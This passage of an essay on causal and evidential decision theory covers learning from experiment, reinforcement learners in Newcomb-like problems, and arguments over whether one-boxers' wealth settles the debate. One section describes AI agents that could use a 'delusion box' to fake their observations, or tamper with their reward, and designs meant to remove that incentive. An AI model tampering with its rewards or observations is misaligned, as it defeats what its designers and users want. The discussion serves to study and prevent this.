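When a grower sprays and gets a good crop, the credences in K1 and K2 both rise from 0.4 to 0.5, because a sprayed crop was certain to survive under either hypothesis. The grower has learned only that K3 is false, not that the spray saved the crop. Spraying again is the better choice for next year, and the crop is then certain to survive, so the grower will learn nothing from the next harvest. After 30 years of spraying and 30 good crops, the credences will still be 0.5 and 0.5, and if K2 is true, the grower will have wasted 300.

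The grower would learn more from an unreliable spray. Suppose again that it fails one time in ten when K1 is true. After *n* good crops in a row, the odds of K1 to K2 are 0.9ⁿ to 1. After 20 good crops, the credence in K1 is about 0.108, low enough for the grower to stop spraying. A single loss after a good crop would instead show that K1 is true, because the good crop rules out K3 and the loss rules out K2.

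This kind of learning assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. Suppose the spray ruins the crop, a possibility the grower never considered. The grower sprays, loses the crop, becomes certain of K3 and stops spraying. The next crop survives, which is impossible under K3, so conditionalization would require dividing by zero and gives no new credences. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that learners who update by Bayes' rule can become confident and wrong when none of their hypotheses fits the environment.

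### When to try the other act

Leaving the trees unsprayed for a year would show the grower whether K1 or K2 is true. Suppose the grower has had one good sprayed crop and has *n* seasons left.

- Spraying every year is worth 90*n*.
- Skipping one year and then doing whatever is best is worth 0.5 × 100*n* + 0.5 × 90(*n* − 1) = 95*n* − 45.

Skipping spraying for a year loses 40 on average in that year and gains 5 on average in every later one, so it is the better plan if the grower has ten or more seasons left. This also holds in the first year. Over ten seasons, leaving the trees unsprayed in the first year is worth 722, while spraying them that year is worth at most 718.

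A causal decision theorist can reach this result without a separate rule about curiosity, because knowing whether the orchard needs spray is a consequence of skipping a year and leads to better choices later. A grower who considers only the coming harvest will keep spraying and never find out whether the orchard needs it.

The grower can learn more cheaply by leaving only a tenth of the trees unsprayed. This cuts the expected cost from 40 to 4 and makes the experiment worthwhile even with only two seasons left, provided the trees are alike and the spray doesn't drift. A neighbour with similar trees may already have left them unsprayed, in which case the grower could use those results instead.

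Trying the other act is riskier if it might be disastrous. Aryal and colleagues simulate a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the lever that rewards more often also has some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian learner that started out 1% confident of the risk had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for one that started out 99% confident.

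It was also 4% for what Aryal and colleagues call an infra-Bayesian agent, which does not assign the risk a probability and judges each lever by the worse of the two cases. When 99% of worlds were safe, this caution led to a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best possible policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian learner with accurate expectations. Good predictions made before any results came in therefore helped a great deal in both settings.

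### Past acts as evidence

The calculation for the levers or the orchard becomes more complicated if the agent's choices are symptoms of something. Everitt and colleagues cover this in their sequential version of causal decision theory, which describes an agent that alternates between acting and observing. At each step it chooses an act *a* and receives a percept *e*, which is everything it observes at that step and has a utility u(e). Let *h* be the history of its acts and percepts so far. The value of an act is

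V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Here V(h, a, e) is the value of carrying on with the agent's policy after seeing *e*. It is zero once the agent reaches the end of its lifetime, so the agent can start from the last step and work backwards. The probability of each percept depends on a hidden state *s*, such as whichever of K1, K2 and K3 is true:

P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s | h) · P(e | s, h, a)

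The weight P(s | h) depends on everything the agent has done and observed so far, but not on the act it is now considering. A past act arose from its ordinary causes, so the agent can treat it as evidence about those causes. When the agent considers a new act, it asks what would happen if it intervened to perform that act, and an intervention would provide no evidence about the hidden state.

The grower described earlier tends to spray in years when the crop needs it, without knowing why. While choosing, this grower should have a credence of 0.4 in K1. After spraying but before the harvest, the credence should be 0.72, because the grower has learned that they sprayed this year. If the crop survives, the credence rises to 0.9 rather than 0.5. An experiment is then much less attractive, and skipping a year would be worthwhile only with more than 81 seasons left.

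Everitt and colleagues compare the theories using a longer version of the kitten case, in which the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The causal and action-evidential agents both see the doctor, but only the causal agent later pets the kitten. The policy-evidential agent does neither, because it treats its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is already healthy.

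The recursion doesn't always give the same values as Maher's calculations. It uses P(s | h) to predict the next percept, but evaluates everything after that with credences that already count the first act as evidence. In Professor Finkelstein's experiment with 90% reliable predictions, Maher's method gave looking a value of −0.5. The recursion gives it 0.62, because it evaluates the later bet with the high credence in heads that the agent would have after looking. An agent that followed the recursion would therefore look. A causal decision theorist who agrees with Maher would have to keep using P(s | h) for the whole plan.

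A causal agent's decision also depends on what the hidden state includes. If the grower left out the hidden state and treated survival as a matter of chance, 80% for sprayed crops and 72% for unsprayed ones, even a causal agent would leave the trees alone. It would do the same if it merged K1, K2 and K3 into one state. Everitt and colleagues show that, in general, removing the hidden state in this way leaves the probability of every history unchanged, so no record of what the grower did and harvested could favor one model over the other. They describe how to choose between such models as an open question.

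Tossing a coin to decide whether to spray would help the grower tell the two models apart. We would expect about 40% of unsprayed crops to survive under the model with K1, K2 and K3, and about 72% under the model without them.

### Predictions that experience would keep correcting

No single harvest could refute the figure of 70 for spraying. But if a great many orchards like this one were sprayed and gained only 40 on average, the figure would clearly be wrong. In the blog post *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (CDT and EDT are causal and evidential decision theory), abramdemski (2018) gives a similar principle, that "you should not be able to systematically correct your counterfactuals". Under this principle, if an agent repeatedly faces similar situations, its predictions for the acts it takes should not keep differing from what happens.

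The post's example is an unfair game of matching pennies. You choose heads or tails, and the other player sees your choice before responding, so you always get 0. Suppose you know this but think the side you didn't choose would have gotten you 1. If *c* is your credence that you will choose heads, then heads is worth 1 − *c* and tails is worth *c*, so you prefer the side you think you are less likely to choose. Your choices become unpredictable to you, and you come to value each side at 1/2, even though you have never won anything.

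Now suppose you can refuse to play and receive 1/4. A causal agent with these beliefs will go on playing for an expected 1/2 and receiving 0. An evidential agent will refuse, because it knows that it gets 0 whenever it plays. (The post has the evidential agent continuing to play, which must be a slip, since it says just before this that such an agent expects 0.)

A causal decision theorist doesn't have to accept these beliefs. The other player responds to what you do, so your choice causes your loss. If you had chosen tails, the other player would have seen tails and beaten you anyway. Heads and tails are therefore both worth 0, and causal decision theory recommends taking the 1/4. abramdemski likewise blames the agent's poor results on a bad account of the counterfactuals.

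This answer is harder to give when someone has predicted the choice instead of seeing it. In Gallow's version of Death in Damascus, a traveller who is 80% confident of going to Aleppo values each city at 5. Over many such journeys, trips to Aleppo would average 4 and trips to Damascus 1, for an overall average of 3.4, so the traveller would consistently overestimate both.

The traveller can reply that this is no surprise. After choosing Aleppo, they would lower its value to 4 and raise the value of Damascus to 6. A record of trips to Aleppo would confirm the 4 but couldn't confirm or correct the 6, because nobody observes what would have happened in Damascus. If the traveller judged each city by past trips there, they would compare 4 for Aleppo with 1 for Damascus, which are the news values. Applying the principle to every act therefore moves a causal agent's expectations towards those of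 an evidential agent, as the post's title suggests.

However, abramdemski adds the "major caveat" that the principle doesn't constrain beliefs about acts the agent never takes. A grower who always sprays could be certain that an unsprayed crop would die, or certain that it would survive, and no harvest would correct either belief. Causal and evidential agents could both be right about the results of their own acts and still act differently.

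One way to extend the principle is to require the agent to take every act with some small probability, then see what happens as that probability approaches zero. abramdemski thinks this might be convincing, but only if there were a reason to treat causal agents as the limit of agents that experiment in this way. The random choices would also have to be independent of everything else that affects the outcome, and a good enough predictor might make that impossible.

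### Learning only from payoffs

Some artificial agents have no beliefs about causes at all. A simple reinforcement learner keeps a running estimate of how well each act has paid. When it takes an act and receives a reward *r*, it moves its estimate Q for that act part of the way towards *r*:

new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + α · r

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. The agent mostly takes the act with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others. This rule applies to a single repeated choice. For longer problems, the rule also includes an estimate of future rewards.

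In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study how reinforcement learners behave when the environment responds to their policy, the set of probabilities with which they choose their acts. They give the example of driverless cars. If a car drove carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and nobody knew which to expect, careful driving might well have the better record. But once other drivers know that the car is always careful, they may start cutting in front of it. Its results on the careful days would then be a poor guide to the results of driving carefully every day.

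In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the learner will take one box, and fills the opaque box with probability *p*. One-boxing pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing pays 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average for one box | Average for both boxes | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
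| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

Whatever its current policy, the learner finds that two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing, so it takes both boxes more and more often. Its average payoff, 5 + 5*p*, falls as it does so. It ends up earning 5 by two-boxing, when always taking one box would have earned 10.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the learner's policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy, and it eventually takes only the acts with the highest estimates. Then the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the learner ever takes under it is optimal given the policy itself. In this Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

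The learner reaches the causal answer without a causal model because its random choices work like an experiment. The predictor knows the policy but not which act the learner will randomly select. The contents of the box are therefore independent of that act, just as infestation is independent of spraying when a coin flip determines which orchards to spray.

If the learner stops experimenting too soon, it can get stuck elsewhere. Bell and colleagues show that the only requirement then is that all the acts it still takes do equally well, which is trivially true if it only ever takes one box. Like the grower who always sprays, it gets no results that could correct its estimate of the act it has abandoned.

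Some learners never settle on a policy. In a version of Death in Damascus where Death knows the traveller's policy, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimate can't do this, so the city it favors keeps changing. In a variant where being caught in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In simulations, learners that gradually made their choices less random reliably found this policy if they did so slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-act problem in which even learners of this kind almost surely never converge.

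If the predictor instead foresees the act itself, one-boxing nearly always pays a million and two-boxing nearly always pays a thousand, so a learner that compares these averages takes one box. Bell and colleagues note that ordinary methods can handle this version if the agent can't randomize unpredictably. The earlier *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found experimentally that basic learners in Newcomb's problem settled on the act with the highest expected payoff.

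*Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) draws the general conclusion in its title and describes it as trivial to prove. This doesn't conflict with the theorem of Bell and colleagues, because the two papers' learners record different things. Bell and colleagues' learner chooses a policy but records payoffs for individual acts. If it recorded payoffs for whole policies, it would find that "always take one box" earns 10 and "always take both" earns 5, and would choose one box. What a learner does therefore depends on what it records payoffs for and what the predictor responds to.

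The infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues also takes one box, but it does not learn to do so. They give the agent the complete table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so in their words "there is nothing to be learned". Depending on the prediction, one-boxing pays 10 or 0 and two-boxing pays 11 or 1. The agent compares policies, including how each would affect the prediction, and takes one box if the predictor is more than 55% accurate. In another of their experiments, the chances of a payout may change at every step for unknown reasons, and the agent draws no conclusions from past payoffs.

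Sometimes a person or program assigns the payoffs. In Oesterheld (2019), an overseer scores each of the agent's acts by its expected utility, and the agent tries to maximize its score. The overseer needs a decision theory to calculate the scores, and the agent needs one to decide how to earn them. Which of the two theories describes the agent's behavior depends on the situation. The agent's choices in Newcomb's problem may therefore reflect its overseer's decision theory as much as anything the agent has observed.

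### Results the agent never sees

People often care about things that will happen after their deaths. Suppose the grower is old and could plant walnut trees for a niece at a cost of 10. The grower won't live to see the trees bear nuts, but thinks they have a 50% chance of thriving, which would be worth 100. The value of planting is 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. Causal decision theory can count this outcome because it doesn't require the agent to observe it.

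A different grower might care only about their own peace of mind. Believing that the niece will be provided for would give this grower comfort worth 15. Planting the trees would produce the belief, but so would a hypnotist who charges 5.

| | Value to a grower who cares about the niece's harvest | Value to a grower who cares only about peace of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Plant the trees | 40 | 5 |
| Visit the hypnotist | −5 | 10 |
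| Do neither | 0 | 0 |

Both growers can follow causal decision theory and agree about what each act would cause, but the first assigns utilities to states of the world, and the second assigns them to their own experiences.

Some formal versions of the theory settle this choice. Halpern and Piermont assign utilities to complete settings of a model's variables, which can include the niece's harvest. Everitt and colleagues assign utilities to percepts, and their agent "does not care what happens" after the end of its lifetime. Taken literally, this means the agent would plant the walnuts only if doing so gave it a more pleasant percept while it was alive. A causal decision theorist needn't accept this feature of their model.

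Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, shows how an artificial agent could care about things it doesn't observe. He compares it to caring about his dogs, which are out of sight. He can't hear them, so he infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from this that they are reasonably happy. His agent likewise begins by inferring a model of its environment from what it has done and observed. It then calculates utility from the model:

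u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Here *q* is the model, and *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states, including those the agent can't observe directly.

The difference matters if the agent can tamper with its own observations. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent choose what it will observe. Suppose an agent's utility is the reward it observes, which is at most 1 per step. With the box, it can observe a reward of 1 at every step, which is more than it averages without the box. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. The grower who goes to the hypnotist reasons in much the same way.

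Hibbard gives an example of an agent that would not replace its observations with invented ones. Its environment has three variables that change at each step. The agent observes two of them and can normally infer the third, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever its act matches that hidden variable. If it invented its observations, it would lose track of the hidden variable, because one of the variables departs from its usual pattern at random 1% of the time. Hibbard proves that the agent will leave its observations alone, since it needs them to act well and they have no value to it except as information about the hidden variable.

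This motive for honest observation has limits. Hibbard points out that if the environment were fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by observing it. The agent's designers also have to describe what it should care about before they know what its model will contain. An instruction to keep John Smith healthy is useless if nothing in the model matches him. The agent also calculates utility from its model, so if the model is wrong, it may work hard for something that isn't happening.

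*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some utility functions directly endorse self-delusion, even when they depend on the state of the world and not on observed rewards. For example, an agent might want to be inside a delusion box. Hibbard's agent avoids this problem because of the particular thing it cares about and its need for information to bring that thing about.

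Later work treats observations and rewards as separate targets for interference. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues ask whether capable learners will always find ways to get their reward without doing what people want. In the 2021 journal version, they distinguish tampering with the function that calculates the reward from tampering with the information that function receives. They propose design principles intended to remove an agent's incentive to do either.

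Even a grower who cares about the niece's harvest can't learn from this bequest, because the result will come too late. A learner that relied only on its own payoffs couldn't update its estimate. The grower can still base the 50% on how walnut trees have done on similar land and what other heirs did with them.

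## Whether observed payoffs can count against the theory

The grower can use a harvest to correct beliefs about the spray, then apply the same rule to better credences. We might hope to test the rule itself similarly, by observing how well people who follow it do. Newcomb's problem seems like a good test case, because people who follow causal decision theory there nearly always end up poorer than people who don't.

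### The argument from the wealth of one-boxers

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published a careful version of this argument in 2012. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) sets it out in roughly these steps.

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
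3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So causal decision theory is committed to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Their first premise, that one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers, follows from the news values calculated earlier. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

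The second premise is there because a rational choice can turn out badly through bad luck. Two-boxers can't blame bad luck, since they knew before choosing that they would probably get only $1,000. Nobody has to run the experiment, because, as Wells notes in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, anyone justified in believing the description of the problem is justified in believing that one-boxers do better.

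Wells also warns against a version of the argument that assumes its own conclusion. In this version, an act is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return, calculated from the averages above. "Expected return" is then just another name for news value, which causal decision theorists deny is the right thing to maximize. Wells prefers to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose rationally. Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers are richer but explain it differently.

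### Unequal opportunities

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". The opaque box was already empty when they chose. Gibbard and Harper had concluded that someone who predicts behavior well can make irrational people rich by rewarding predicted irrationality. Lewis preferred to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", since the irrational choice does not cause the reward.

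Wells illustrates the reply with a game called Bluecomb. An observer looks at each player and puts the million in the opaque box if the player seems to have blue eyes. Every month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue becomes far richer but leaves $1,000 behind every month, while Green could not have done better. Wells argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by scanning for some brain property that one-boxers tend to have, that property explains their wealth just as eye color explains Blue's.

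Gibbard and Harper made a similar point with two transparent boxes. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* retells it in a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Their friend Fred could see a million dollars in one box and $1,000 in the other, and he took only the million. Erica agrees that Fred was foolish to leave the $1,000. But Fred ended up richer than players who saw an empty box and sensibly took both, so his riches can't show that he was rational.

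Erica answers, as Ahmed does, that comparing people's riches is fair only if they face the same choice, meaning they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred could see the million and the others could see that it was missing, so they faced different choices. In the original problem, nobody can see into the opaque box, and one-boxers and two-boxers start with the same evidence.

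This answer also deals with Bluecomb. Wells assumes that the players know their own eye color, so Blue and Green have different evidence about the opaque box. An evidentialist can therefore agree that Green chooses better than Blue and still think that two-boxers in Newcomb's problem choose badly.

Ahmed and causal decision theorists still disagree about whether a difference the players don't know about can make a comparison between them unfair. Ahmed thinks it can't if their choices are otherwise the same. Causal decision theorists think it can, because nobody can take money that isn't there, whatever they believe.

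The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Adam Bales also rejects the argument against two-boxing. A standard meant to be neutral might count a comparison as fair if people's circumstances differ only in what they do and in what their acts make a difference to. But this standard can't decide between the theories until we have decided what kind of difference matters, because the two sides would disagree about whether one-boxing makes a difference to the million. The comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers is unfair if making a difference means influencing whether the million is there, but fair if it means being evidence that the million is there.

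### Why more results would not settle it

Gallow gives a formula that makes the disagreement exact. Suppose a person does act A over and over again. What act B would have earned on average in the same circumstances is

R(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(B & K)

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, this gives four figures.

| | In the circumstances one-boxers face | In the circumstances two-boxers face |
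|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Erica measures success by what people earn in their own circumstances, so she compares the $990,000 average for people who take one box with the $11,000 average for people who take both. Chloe compares the two choices with the contents of the box held fixed, in which case taking both always yields $1,000 more.

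Erica imagines a long series of games because a player's average will almost certainly get closer to the expected figure. But Chloe already accepts that one-boxers will average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, so watching another million games would only make them both more confident of figures they agree on. Erica also accepts the other two figures, which describe what the players would have earned by choosing differently.

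If an unforeseeable coin toss made each choice, the results would give Chloe's comparison directly, as random choices did for the payoff-based learners described earlier. Erica can accept those results too. She would say that they concern people whose choices are not evidence about the prediction, while her own choice is evidence about it.

If the million kept turning up for players whose coin flips assigned them to take one box, Chloe would need to explain the pattern. She might come to believe that the choice somehow influences the box's contents, and causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box. She would have changed her beliefs about causes while keeping the same decision rule.

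Everitt and colleagues hold that, whatever the theories imply, the better rule is the one that wins, meaning the one that gets the most utility. They say that an agent wins Newcomb's problem by taking one box and the kitten case by petting the kitten, so neither theory always wins. But in their version of the kitten case, agents who pet the kitten average −7 and agents who don't average −2, because those who pet it are more likely to have the parasite. Petting wins, by 1, only if we hold the agent's health fixed. If we hold the contents of the boxes fixed in the same way, two-boxing wins. Everitt and colleagues have therefore used Erica's comparison for Newcomb's problem and Chloe's for the kitten case.

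Chloe's comparison also has a difficulty. Gallow describes a game in which $100 is behind whichever of two doors the predictor thought you wouldn't choose, and the predictions are 80% reliable. People who choose either door average $20, but they would have averaged $80 by choosing the other. If a choice is irrational whenever the alternative would have earned more in the same circumstances, both choices are irrational.

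Chloe eventually concludes that we can recognize rational people by the wealth they create in the long run, not by the wealth they end up with. The wealth they create is the long-run counterpart of the improvement news described earlier, which favors two-boxing. It is −$60 for each door, so neither door is worse.

### Lewis's standoff

Lewis thought that his reply was consistent but that one-boxers were free to reject it. He had hoped to show that a predictor could leave rational people poor under anyone's idea of rationality, including an evidentialist's, but he concluded that he couldn't show this.

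To see why, suppose the predictor announces that it will now provide the million only if it expects the agent to act irrationally by evidential standards. There are three possibilities.

- If one-boxing is irrational by those standards, the million will almost certainly be there for agents who take one box and missing for those who take both. One-boxing then has the higher news value, so it is rational after all.
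- If two-boxing is irrational, the million will almost certainly be there for agents who take both boxes. Two-boxing then has the higher news value.
- If neither is irrational, the million will never be there. Two-boxing then has the higher news value by $1,000, so one-boxing is irrational.

No predictor could carry out the policy, because each possibility contradicts itself. If an evidentialist expects an act to go with enough extra money, the expectation makes the act rational by evidential standards. An evidentialist can therefore end up poor only unexpectedly, whereas two-boxers expect it. Lewis called the dispute a standoff because two-boxers think the one-boxers' riches prove nothing, one-boxers think they prove a great deal, and both positions are consistent.

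### Cases in which evidentialists end up poorer

Lewis's argument concerns a single choice. Wells constructs a problem with two choices in a row, in which an evidentialist can foresee ending up poorer than a causal decision theorist.

Someone tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 check in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 bill if it lands tails. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor, who we can assume is always right, has predicted which you will do and set a light. The light is on if the box contains the check and you were going to take the box for free. It is off if the box contains the bill and you were going to pay. In the other two cases, another coin toss determines whether the light is on. You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

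| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| News value of paying for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| News value of taking it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

After looking, an evidentialist would pay for the box whether the light was on or off. Before looking, the evidentialist can see that this plan would lose $2,000 on average, while paying the $2,000 fee and then taking the box for free would lose only $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks and takes the box without paying for either, and gains $1,000 on average. The first coin is fair for everyone, so Wells thinks that the difference in wealth here does reflect how well people choose.

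According to Weatherson, Ahmed replied in 2020 that the two players are not in the same situation when they first choose, because each knows which theory they will follow later. Weatherson answers that the players in Newcomb's problem differ in a similar way, since a two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument fails too.

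Weatherson also offers a game that avoids the complaint. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". A predictor who can't see the coin, but who has correctly predicted the player's strategy, hears this and guesses how the coin landed. The player gets these amounts of utility:

| Coin and choice | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
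| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "up" after heads. After tails, an evidentialist says "down", expecting the predictor to have foreseen this and to guess correctly, which pays 44. But this strategy always reveals how the coin landed, so the evidentialist averages 42, from 40 after heads and 44 after tails. Gallow's version of causal decision theory recommends "up" after tails as well. Always saying "up" reveals nothing about the coin, so the predictor has to guess at random, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

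Weatherson does not take this as a refutation of evidential decision theory. If we replaced the 400 with anything between 0 and 60, the evidentialist would have the higher average. But the two theories disagree only about what to do after tails, when the 400 is no longer available. So the comparison of wealth depends on a payoff that, on either theory, is irrelevant to the choice they disagree about. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use such comparisons to defend their theory. Defenders of a theory that evaluates whole policies in advance might still be able to use them.

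### The value an act would actually have

Andrew Bacon (2022) argues for causal decision theory from the value of an act instead of the wealth of the people who choose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he shows that only causal decision theory maximizes the expectation of actual value, which he considers the basic quantity that should guide action.

We can illustrate the idea with Lewis's formula. Let the actual value of an act, *a*(A), be how good the outcome would in fact be if the agent did A. The agent usually doesn't know this, but it can average over the possibilities. If K is the true dependency hypothesis, then *a*(A) equals u(A & K), so the expectation is

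E[*a*(A)] = Σ P(K) · u(A & K) = U(A)

In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know the actual value of either act but can be certain that two-boxing has the higher one.

The news value of an act is instead E[*a*(A) | A], what the agent would expect the act's actual value to be if it learned that it had done A. One-boxers' average winnings are evidence of this quantity. An evidentialist maximizes news value, and so sometimes chooses an act while certain that another act has a higher actual value.

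This is a strong point against evidential decision theory, but an evidentialist can question what "would" means here, since the calculation works only if "would" is read as holding the contents of the box fixed. *Two-boxing is irrational* expresses doubt that English conditionals always work this way, but accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that theirs do. An evidentialist who makes the same concession to Bacon can accept his result and still deny that a rational agent should pursue actual value, as defined with such conditionals.

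### Binding oneself before the prediction

Causal decision theorists can also agree that being a one-boxer would be useful. If the predictor hasn't yet made the prediction, an agent may be able to influence it, for example by signing the $300,000 contract described earlier, with its $2,000 fine for taking both boxes. Everitt and colleagues calculate these dollar values for the contract.

| Plan | Causal value | News value |
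|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Don't sign, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Don't sign, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 |

Unlike the causal agent, an evidential agent doesn't sign, because it knows that it will take one box anyway.

After signing the contract, the agent still uses causal rather than evidential decision theory. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes would now pay $999,000, while taking one would pay $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both would cost the agent $1,000, while taking one would cost nothing. One-boxing is better by $1,000 in either case, so it is the right choice by the ordinary causal calculation.

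Signing is worthwhile only if it can influence the prediction, so it would be a waste of money if the predictor had already filled the boxes. An agent that was 50% confident that the million was there would value signing and then taking one box at $200,000, much less than the $501,000 it could expect by taking both without a contract.

In the table, the agent is 50% confident of getting the million if it doesn't sign. An agent that was sure it would take both boxes without the contract, and trusted the predictor, would expect only $11,000 and would be willing to pay up to $989,000 to sign. An evidentialist will point out that one-boxers get the same advantage for free. The causal decision theorist can agree, since the predictor has made it expensive to be a two-boxer. But this doesn't show that an agent facing boxes that are already full or empty should leave $1,000 behind.

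An agent might not need a contract if it could train itself to take one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that causal decision theorists can call it rational to cultivate this disposition, even though the act it leads to is irrational. Someone who takes both boxes may have failed to prepare rationally, but taking both is still the rational act in their present circumstances. The agent evaluates the training and the later choice separately, and only the training can cause a favorable prediction.

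This limits what kind of agent a causal agent would want to become. Suppose it can change its dispositions on Monday and will play two games later in the week. The predictor in one game scanned its brain on Sunday, and the predictor in the other will scan it on Tuesday. Becoming a one-boxer can influence Tuesday's prediction but not Sunday's. The agent would therefore choose to take one box in the game with the Tuesday scan and two boxes in the game with the Sunday scan, whereas an evidentialist would take one box in each. A commenter on the blog post *can you control the past* says that people call the theory such an agent would adopt "Son-of-CDT", and objects that it still ignores correlations from before the change.

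People who favor one-boxing because commitment pays may not be evidentialists. Schwarz found that few one-boxers in an undergraduate class were evidentialists. Many of these one-boxers agreed that their reasoning would also support taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where evidential decision theory recommends taking both.

### Being unsure which theory is correct

An agent who has followed this debate may not be certain that causal decision theory is correct. In 2016 William MacAskill argued that agents should take this uncertainty into account when they choose. One way is to average the values that competing decision theories give each act, weighting each theory by the agent's credence in it.

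Suppose *q* is the agent's credence in evidential decision theory and 1 − *q* is its credence in causal decision theory. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is better by $979,000 according to the first theory and worse by $1,000 according to the second. If a dollar counts equally under both, the agent should take one box when

979,000*q* > 1,000(1 − *q*)

This is true if *q* is above about 0.1%, so an agent who is 99% confident of causal decision theory should take one box. If the transparent box held $900,000, taking one box would be better by only $80,000 on the evidential view and worse by $900,000 on the causal view, so the agent should do it only if *q* is above about 92%. This could explain why some people want to take both boxes when the transparent one holds a large sum but not when it holds a small one.

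MacAskill and four co-authors extended this reasoning in 2021. Suppose 1,000 agents, including you, each face the $900,000 version, and you are sure the others will choose as you do. All the winnings go to charity, and you value each agent's winnings equally. Your choice causes a difference of $900,000, but it is evidence of a difference of 1,000 × $80,000 = $80 million, so you should take one box if *q* is above about 1.1%. MacAskill and his co-authors argue that if the universe contains enough agents like you, an altruist who is fairly confident of causal decision theory should usually act as evidential decision theory recommends.

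On this approach, a good argument can change what an agent does even if the agent learns nothing new about the boxes. Bacon's argument might lower *q*, and Ahmed's might raise it. Conditionalizing on more records of one-boxers getting rich should not change *q*. Both theories imply the same payoffs for the same choices, so the records are equally likely whichever theory is correct.

However, the approach needs some way to compare the theories' values. Counting dollars equally under both theories seems natural in Newcomb's problem, but it is a further assumption, and a different exchange rate would change every threshold above. A causal decision theorist can also object that if causal decision theory is correct, someone who takes one box as a hedge is still choosing irrationally. MacAskill could reply that we also need advice for people who don't know which theory is correct, just as we need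 advice for people who don't know whether it will rain.

A more general objection is that averaging over theories is itself a fixed rule. An agent might doubt that rule too, and wonder whether to follow only the theory it finds most credible. It could assign credences to these two ways of handling uncertainty, but it would then need another rule for combining them. Unless the agent continues like this forever, it must eventually use some rule without weighing it against the alternatives.
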